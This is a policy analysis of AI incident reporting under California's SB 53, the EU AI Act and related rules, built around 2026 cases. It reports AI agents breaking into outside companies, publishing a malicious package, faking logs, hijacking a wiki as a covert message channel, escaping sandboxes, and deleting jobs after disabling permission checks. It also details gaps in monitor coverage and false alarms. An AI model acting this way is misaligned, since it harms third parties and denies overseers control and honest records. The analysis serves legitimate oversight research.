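The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met because, as far as they know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. SB 53 exempts only tests meant to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question, whereas Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside any evaluation.

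Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. An incident with limited financial harm and no injuries also falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses described in the statute.

A reasonable reply is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and the agents did something close to both, though not on the scale the law requires. In August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. A developer that has said this in public would struggle to argue that the incident revealed no added risk. It could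 still argue that the increase was not material, or that it did not concern harm on that scale.

The case for mandatory reporting was therefore weak in July and much stronger by the end of August. But if OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, a California report would have been due on August 4, three weeks before the log-faking became public. OpenAI could have found the faking earlier in its own records, but only by investigating. Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the test is that a developer may need to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it can tell whether it must report, although reports are supposed to help answer those questions.

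California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That is fair as a general point, but in Mission Local's account, neither Snow nor the spokesperson identified which part of the threshold the breach did not meet. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood had published their findings.

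Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened.

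New York and Illinois will face the same uncertainty when their laws take effect because, according to Arnold and Llerena, all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable, so regulators may hear about them only by chance.

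Much of the disagreement concerns Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on models not yet placed on the market or put into service. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it arose from pre-release testing.

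By contrast, DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, because it was already on sale in Europe.

DIGITAL SME's argument for requiring a report depends on a small part of what happened. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model drove the main attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had been testing only the unreleased model, the damage to Hugging Face might have been almost the same, but the argument would not have applied.

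The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. That reading would narrow the exemption considerably, since developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover models that escape from tests.

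Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot stop applying when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Act's limit on real-world testing gives his view some support. But an escape is an awkward fit for that term, because nobody chose to run a test.

Even if the Act applied, the incident had to be serious to require a report. No one had died and no critical infrastructure had failed, so it could qualify only through serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. Hugging Face's first statement did not establish whether either had occurred. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is easier to apply because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches does not require injury. If the breach fell into that category and OpenAI became aware of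 it on July 20, the first report was due by July 25.

### Incidents with less visible harm

Other incidents caused less obvious damage, and most took longer to come out.

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers share code. On September 11, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv, OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

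In the spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Reuters revealed this in early September. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. PYMNTS, also citing Reuters, gives the same account. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI filed only after the news broke and Euractiv meant that it had not filed before then, but neither outlet says this.

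OpenAI published other cases itself. On July 20 it described a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On September 16 it disclosed further cases of what it called misalignment, in which models had taken unexpected actions, along with an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. A blog post does not by itself satisfy the EU reporting duty.

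The news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 past test runs. It found six problematic runs in three separate incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

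In a later Anthropic case, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the US government and made it public in October.

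| Incident | Harm known when it became public | Time before disclosure | Authorities told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Access to some internal datasets and credentials | 10 days from the break-in to OpenAI's statement | Law enforcement, by Hugging Face; AI Office, by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Unauthorised access | About 3 months for the earliest | In talks with the Commission by July 31 |
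| German wiki (OpenAI) | Takeover of a dormant site | About 4 months | AI Office, according to some accounts |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Disputed: harmless use or an attempted exploit | About 4 months | No formal report to the AI Office |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | About 5 months for the earliest | US government |

Mission Local says that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's unauthorised access, similar incidents at Meta, or the German website.

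The delays have different causes. Anthropic apparently did not know about its April incident until it searched for such cases, so a stricter reporting threshold would not have produced an earlier report. Journalists and outside researchers revealed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI developers, hacked companies and government evaluators. The brief does not list mandatory reports among these sources, although several jurisdictions already require them.

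The low-harm incidents may have been the most useful ones to know about early. The wiki and RubyGems episodes happened in the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face. On the wiki, agents communicated through a channel they had improvised, and OpenAI later said such channels were central to the July breach. A regulator that heard about the wiki in May would have had about six weeks before the breach to ask what else the agents were using to communicate. It might still have missed the significance, as OpenAI did when its own staff saw similar behaviour.

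The amount of harm also depends on the victim's security. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. The same agents might have done far more harm to a company with weaker security, or none to one with stronger security. A threshold based on harm would treat these cases differently, even though the developer had the same problem with its models in each.

The RubyGems incident also raises the question of who decides what happened. The researchers say agents tried to attack a service that many programmers rely on, while OpenAI says the agents read some public pages. The developer first decides whether to report, and it has an interest in the milder version. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may be reading the EU reporting duty fairly narrowly.

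These incidents don't show that every escaped agent needs an expedited report. The most harmful known case reached the AI Office despite the EU's threshold. Arnold and Llerena, who want wider reporting, think that only a small subset of incidents needs a rapid response and that many others, like the Hugging Face breach, could follow a slower timetable. A quarterly report covering April to June would have told a regulator about the wiki episode in July, well before the press found out in September. This assumes that OpenAI had noticed the episode by July and that the rule required it to report minor incidents.

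### Official responses since the summer

Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the visa episode by telling developers to report incidents with their models at once and repair the damage quickly. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The task force's demand calls for faster notice than the state laws do, but without a settled process, developers have little guidance on which incidents to report.

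Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European officials were in talks with both companies by July 31. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. MLex describes these requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Regnier warned developers that an incident report was "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

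The enquiries then focused on the breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

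In November the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This was four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Commission was still asking for a basic count. A periodic report would have supplied one routinely, at least for incidents the developers had detected.

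Voluntary disclosure has left other gaps. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the two groups also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. According to GovAI, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, even after a developer reports an incident.

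Lawyers also disagree about the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that it can go no further than fines and cannot keep a model off the European market. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, lists market removal among the available measures. Article 93 of the Act supports the letter, because it says the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

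Formal investigations now look likely. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that they could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A case on those grounds might not settle whether either company reported its incidents late, but the Commission would probably have to say how far the research exemption extends.

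## Finding incidents in logs and judging the harm

Someone has to find an incident before the developer can report it on either clock. For AI agents, this usually means searching logs, the automatic records of what the developer's models do.

### What a log contains

A typical agent log contains each session's prompt, the model's replies, its calls to tools such as a web browser or command line, and the tools' output. It may also include the chain of thought, which is the text some models write to reason before they act. Logs also record alerts from monitors, which are programs, often AI models, that look for dangerous behaviour. A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs, while an offline monitor checks the record later. A stretch of behaviour that a monitor or a person has marked for review is called a flagged episode until someone judges it.

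A developer's logs usually cover only its own systems. If a model helps someone plan a poisoning, the developer may have the whole conversation but no way to tell whether the person carried out the plan. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this problem "detection asymmetry". The developer has evidence of the dangerous event but can't assess the harm, and the people who could assess it don't know about the event. They see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, since developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

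Outsiders sometimes have the better record of an incident. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. The finding came from an independent report that used data from Transluce, an AI research firm. A security expert at Stanford called the activity borderline hacking and very aggressive scraping. Investigators can count the requests in a log, but they still have to judge whether those requests amounted to an attack.

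### One episode, from search to judgement

One of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July shows how an incident can be searched for, judged and then reassessed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

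Nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. Anthropic began a review on July 23 and found this incident and the two others the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. It published its findings on July 30.

The first two days were mostly triage, the quick sorting of flagged episodes by likely seriousness. Reviewers could then establish from the transcripts which systems the models had entered and what they had taken. In another of the incidents, this included access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic provisionally judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

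Anthropic later retracted part of this. In a follow-up assessment, it re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

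In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts with internet access that the July search had missed. It had gone undetected for about seven months. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress had complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the first three.

A day or two of review was enough to establish what the models had broken into, but not how many incidents there were or why the models acted as they did. A regulator that wants notice within 72 hours should expect a report that is about that complete.

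Live monitoring can find an episode much sooner. When one of OpenAI's agents got out of its test environment on September 20, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to a Fortune report that Parekh cites. Staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

### Which facts a log can settle

| Question | What the log may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model gain access? | The login, the credentials used and the system's reply | Whether the owner had agreed to it |
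| Did data move? | The files or records copied, and where the model sent them | Who read or copied them afterwards |
| Did the developer lose control? | Actions outside the permitted environment, or continued activity after an order to stop | Whether unlogged agents did the same |
| Was anyone injured? | At most, a user's own account | The injury itself, its severity and its cause |
| Was anyone distressed? | What the user typed | How the user felt and behaved after closing the window |
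| What did the model intend? | Its written reasoning and its actions | Whether the reasoning reflects what actually drove the actions |

The first three questions concern computers, and the log is usually the best evidence for answering them. For injury and distress, the developer needs information from the person affected, or from a doctor, a relative or the police. CSET recommends standard fields for incident reports, covering the harm, the people affected, the technical details and the circumstances. It also recommends an independent investigative agency, which could uncover facts that can't be known when the report is due.

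Intent is hard to establish even with a complete transcript. Gomez and colleagues left it out of their criteria for escalating incidents because reviewers can rarely determine it at triage. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. California's deception category depends on intent, which is partly why the Hugging Face breach was hard to classify.

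### Tens of thousands of episodes

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on September 26, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total could grow much larger. Her unnamed sources said that models had escaped from test environments, bypassed safeguards, set up message boards, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitors.

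Most of these episodes, which include both failed and successful attempts, are not known to have caused real-world harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but investigators who work mainly from the developer's logs may not know about harm elsewhere. Two of the victims in Anthropic's cases did not know a model had been in their systems.

The total also mixes real use with tests in which the companies try to make their models misbehave. In one example Mills gives, from published safety tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox (the isolated environment it was working in) in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments with tasks the model could not complete without escaping.

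Other tests give very different figures. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple changes to the set-up cut the rate by up to 96%. In simulated coding tasks that Anthropic built after its summer incidents, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

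These rates are useful for comparing models on the same test. They can't be multiplied by the number of customer sessions to estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use, because few customers give an agent an impossible task in a sandbox it can escape. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its simulated hacking exercise arise in deployment. A developer that doubled its testing would also record roughly twice as many episodes, with no change in the risk to the public. A regulator that looked only at one combined total would think the developer that tested most was the most dangerous.

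Leaving out tests altogether would miss some of the most serious incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A developer therefore needs to record both whether an episode happened in a test and whether it affected anything outside the test. The nine AISI runs would count as both tests and real events, and a regulator would want to hear about them because of their effects outside the test.

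### Why most alerts are false alarms

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a developer's 10 million sessions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of them raises 90 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real.

The general formula is:

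**share of alerts that are true = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the proportion of sessions that are harmful, s is the proportion of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, and f is the proportion of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. With s at 90% and f at 0.1%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Harmful sessions | True alerts per 10 million sessions | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
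|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1.5 in 100 | 135,000 | 9,850 | 93% |

The last row uses the rate of attempted escapes in the Opus 5.5 tests. A developer that tried its monitor on such tests would find nearly every alert real, but on ordinary traffic more than 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be false. If 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, half the alerts would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about 9 harmless sessions in a million.

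People can't read all of these alerts. At 15 minutes each, 10,090 alerts would take about 2,500 hours. Anthropic's internal monitoring sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's own document. At that pace, reviewing all 10,090 alerts would take almost four years.

Developers therefore put a second filter between the monitor and the reviewers. If the filter kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 99% of the false ones, it would leave 81 true alerts and 100 false ones. Reviewers handling 50 cases a week would clear them in under a month, but 19 of the 100 harmful sessions would never reach a person. This also assumes that the filter and the monitor make unrelated mistakes. If both are AI models reading the same misleading text, they may well make the same ones.

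After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much larger search of this kind. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious. Fewer than one flagged transcript in a million belonged to a known incident, but this is not a fair measure of an ordinary monitor's accuracy, because the first scan was deliberately broad and looked for internet access rather than harm. The search does show how much the count that a regulator receives depends on automated judgement.

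Anthropic also reported only that it had found nothing of "similar or worse severity". That is the right threshold for expedited reports, but a periodic report also needs the milder incidents, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary work.

A developer can make its monitor more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Random checks rarely find the harmful sessions a monitor misses. In the example above, there are 10 among almost 10 million unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to read about a million to find one.

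### Traffic that no monitor reads

The calculation assumes that the monitor reads everything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of its models, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the coverage for different types of traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share that an offline monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
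| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the blog post, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic with 0.2% monitoring coverage. At that rate, if the monitor samples each exchange independently, it has about a 2% chance of reading any part of an episode with 10 exchanges and an 86% chance with 1,000. Even in the longer episode, it might read only a harmless-looking step and miss the attack.

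Some activity leaves no log. The same post describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

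A fault can also stop the alerts without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A regulator that asked for the number of alerts would have received a reassuringly low figure. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. Excluding its own testers' work, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and reviewers found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

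### Would two reviewers reach the same judgement?

How an incident is classified may depend on who reviews it. Gomez and colleagues applied eight escalation criteria to ten incidents, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign, an alleged poison plot and psychological harm to chatbot users. They put five in the top category, gave two a lower alert and discarded three. They then varied the facts to see when the result would change. They did not have separate assessors grade the same incidents, and they acknowledge that others might have judged them differently.

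Their results suggest where reviewers would disagree. In one incident, security researchers got into an AI platform's exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-point severity scale, the actual harm rated 2 or 3, but the harm an attacker could have done rated 4 or 5. Two careful reviewers could therefore differ by two points on the same record if one graded actual harm and the other potential harm. The scale also had no suitable category for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The chatbot case rated no higher than 3 in any category, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

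Automated graders disagree too. Anthropic ran several checks over the transcripts of its July incidents. Some would have flagged a large share of the actions in every run. Another would have caught two of the incidents but flagged almost nothing in the PyPI case, because it was misled by the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Context also affects how a model interprets evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without what had come before, they were much more likely to treat the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. These tests covered monitors and models, not severity ratings, but an AI grader reading the same transcripts could make the same mistakes.

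Simple percentages can hide this kind of disagreement when serious incidents are rare. Suppose two reviewers each grade 1,000 flagged episodes and each call 20 of them serious, but only 10 are on both lists. They agree on 980 episodes, or 98%. Most of that agreement would occur by chance, since both call nearly everything minor. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

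Chance agreement here is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96.1%, so kappa is 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For 20 episodes, whether an expedited report was filed would depend on who was on duty. A developer could measure agreement with fairly little effort by having two people grade the same sample without seeing each other's answers, provided the sample included enough serious cases.

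### Privacy, deletion and models on other people's machines

Customers often don't want a developer to keep their conversations, and hospitals, banks and law firms may have legal reasons to forbid it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A monitor can raise an alert during a conversation, but unless the system saves some of the conversation with the alert, a reviewer has little evidence for judging the harm.

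Deletion also makes some attacks harder to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The company says it has caught several attacks only by looking across requests over time.

Thirty days is still a short time to keep logs for incident reporting. A session from January 2 would be deleted by early February, about two months before a report on the first quarter was due. The developer would have to find the episode, judge it and save the relevant facts within those 30 days. Anthropic could find its January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If the same thing had happened in a customer's session under a 30-day limit, the transcript would probably have been deleted by August.

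Privacy also limits who can check the developer's judgement. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic kept all raw conversations on its own servers, where no outside researcher could access them. That protects users, but outsiders cannot reread an episode to see whether they would have graded it differently. The developer may also be unable to contact the people affected. OpenAI said it could not notify the ChatGPT users whose 53 images its agents had posted online, according to a TechCrunch report that Parekh cites.

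When customers run a model on their own machines, they hold the logs. A developer that lets anyone download its model gets no prompts, tool calls or alerts from those copies unless the people running them choose to send some. Otherwise, it would have to learn about incidents from customers, victims or the press. It could therefore truthfully report very few incidents, much as a carmaker reports few crashes to NHTSA when its vehicles send back little data.

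## Choosing the test for a serious incident

Once a developer finds an incident, it must decide whether the incident is serious enough for an expedited report. Lawmakers and researchers have used or proposed six tests for this, and most laws combine several of them. Each test leads to a typical mistake, so the choice depends partly on which mistakes a regulator can tolerate.

### Harm that has occurred

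The most obvious test is whether the incident has hurt someone or damaged something. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly works this way, as do three of the four categories in California's SB 53. People outside the company can often confirm an injury or a power cut, and hardly anyone disputes that a regulator should hear about one. The test leaves out a model's attempt to escape if it affected nobody.

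The typical mistake is to report too late. If someone steals a model's weights, the harm may come months later, when the authorities can do little about the theft. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 avoided this problem. It required developers to report thefts and unauthorised changes to weights that could lead to safety risks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). An amendment on September 5 limited the duty to cases that resulted in injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards, so a theft matters even before anyone is hurt.

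Arnold and Llerena object that if a law covers only deaths and massive damage, the government and the public will learn little new from the reports. That is true of the damage itself. But after a blackout, the developer may be the only one who knows that its model was involved, so even a late report could be useful.

### A fixed quantity of harm

A law can also set a numerical threshold, as SB 53 does with 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage. A number gives companies less room to argue about what "serious" means, and a high threshold keeps a small agency from getting more reports than it can handle.

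The typical mistake is to miss incidents that are bad but not enormous. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below both of California's limits. Those limits are somewhat arbitrary. The casualty figure was 100 until the September 2025 amendment. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked at a hearing where that figure came from, and a spokesperson for Senator Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that they "had to pick a number."

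A numerical test can use much lower numbers and count other things. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, requires banks and other financial companies to report major computer incidents. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds used to classify them:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
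- a financial impact of more than €100,000

The financial threshold is thousands of times lower than California's. A bank can also count affected clients and hours of disruption from its own records during the incident, but counting deaths or estimating damage may take weeks.

DORA's units suit a bank's failed payment system better than an escaped agent, because the developer's own service may keep running normally while the agent is inside someone else's. An AI rule could instead count the outside systems a model entered, the stolen credentials it used, or the computers that ran its code. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, 15 computers ran the model's code. Nobody has established the right limits, and any limit would still put some nearly identical incidents on opposite sides of the line.

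### Listed events that need no harm

Some events are so dangerous that a law can require a report whenever they happen. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization, do this for certain diseases. According to Gomez and colleagues, a country must always notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or a new influenza that infects people.

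For AI, they propose a list of three events: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of model weights; and a developer's loss of control over its model. They think reporting before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The theft of a very capable model's weights could meet all three conditions.

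A list works well at the start of an investigation because the developer's logs usually show whether a listed event happened. The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches already works this way.

A list will miss events that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's visa-form episode involved neither stolen weights nor a weapon, and it is debatable whether the company had "lost control" of its model. No test can confirm loss of control the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox, and the term could cover anything from an agent that ignores one instruction to one that breaks into a company.

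Arnold and Llerena therefore argue that loss of control and deception should each be enough to require a report, but that neither should be a precondition for one. The wording could also be more concrete. "The model accessed a computer system without its owner's permission" is much easier to check than "the developer lost control of the model", and it describes most of the known incidents of 2026.

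### Harm that could have followed

A test based on potential harm covers near misses. The argument for this test is that luck, or the victim's good security, often decides whether an incident hurts anyone. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required a report if an incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A spokesperson for the senator who wrote it told San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. New York later adopted California's narrower definition.

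People typically report too much, because almost any failure could have led to disaster if enough other things had gone wrong. Reviewers will also disagree about what might have happened. For example, a reviewer's rating of the exposed database at Moltbook, an AI platform, depends on how likely they think it was that a criminal would have found it before security researchers did.

Gomez and colleagues limit their near-miss criterion to narrowly averted incidents that reveal a failure affecting other systems or countries. Another possible limit is to count only near misses in which harm would have followed if one more safeguard had failed. That rule would count an agent stopped by the last safeguard before a hospital's network, but not one stopped by the first of five. Developers would have to know how many safeguards remained, which is hard when the network belongs to someone else.

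### How much the event changes what is known

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. They suggest including events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or show failures of safety or security. This test suits learning from incidents better than a casualty count does. It also resembles the drug rules' test for unexpected reactions.

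A simple calculation shows how the value of a report falls as similar reports arrive:

**new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the worry is true ÷ probability if it is false)**

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that developers' test environments are generally unsafe, and that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is five times as likely if they are. One report of such a break-in raises the estimate to about 36%. If the estimate is already 95%, the same report raises it only to about 99%.

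The later break-in may be just as urgent for its victim, so a test based on surprise alone could put a serious but familiar event on the slow clock. Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a separate criterion but rejected it, because they thought it was not enough on its own and that their criteria for patterns and near misses already covered the parts that mattered.

Whether an incident is surprising also depends on who is judging. A few months before the Hugging Face breach, METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. A developer could have called the breach unsurprising, since its agents were also trying to cheat on a test, but most outsiders would have been surprised by an attack on another company. A workable rule would have to compare the event with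 what the regulator already knows. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting a failure by predicting it in its own documents.

Arnold and Llerena accept that the list of informative events will change. They want regulators to have a narrow power to revise it, including by dropping types of event that everyone now understands.

### Small incidents with the same cause

Several incidents can be minor individually but serious together. DORA requires financial companies to combine incidents that share a root cause when they assess severity. Gomez and colleagues adopt the idea for AI, with three kinds of shared cause (technical, capability-related and contextual) and a different time window for each.

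Gomez and colleagues' clearest example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. At the peak, users were generating about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent. They suggest that one image might rate 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, while millions would rate 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up.

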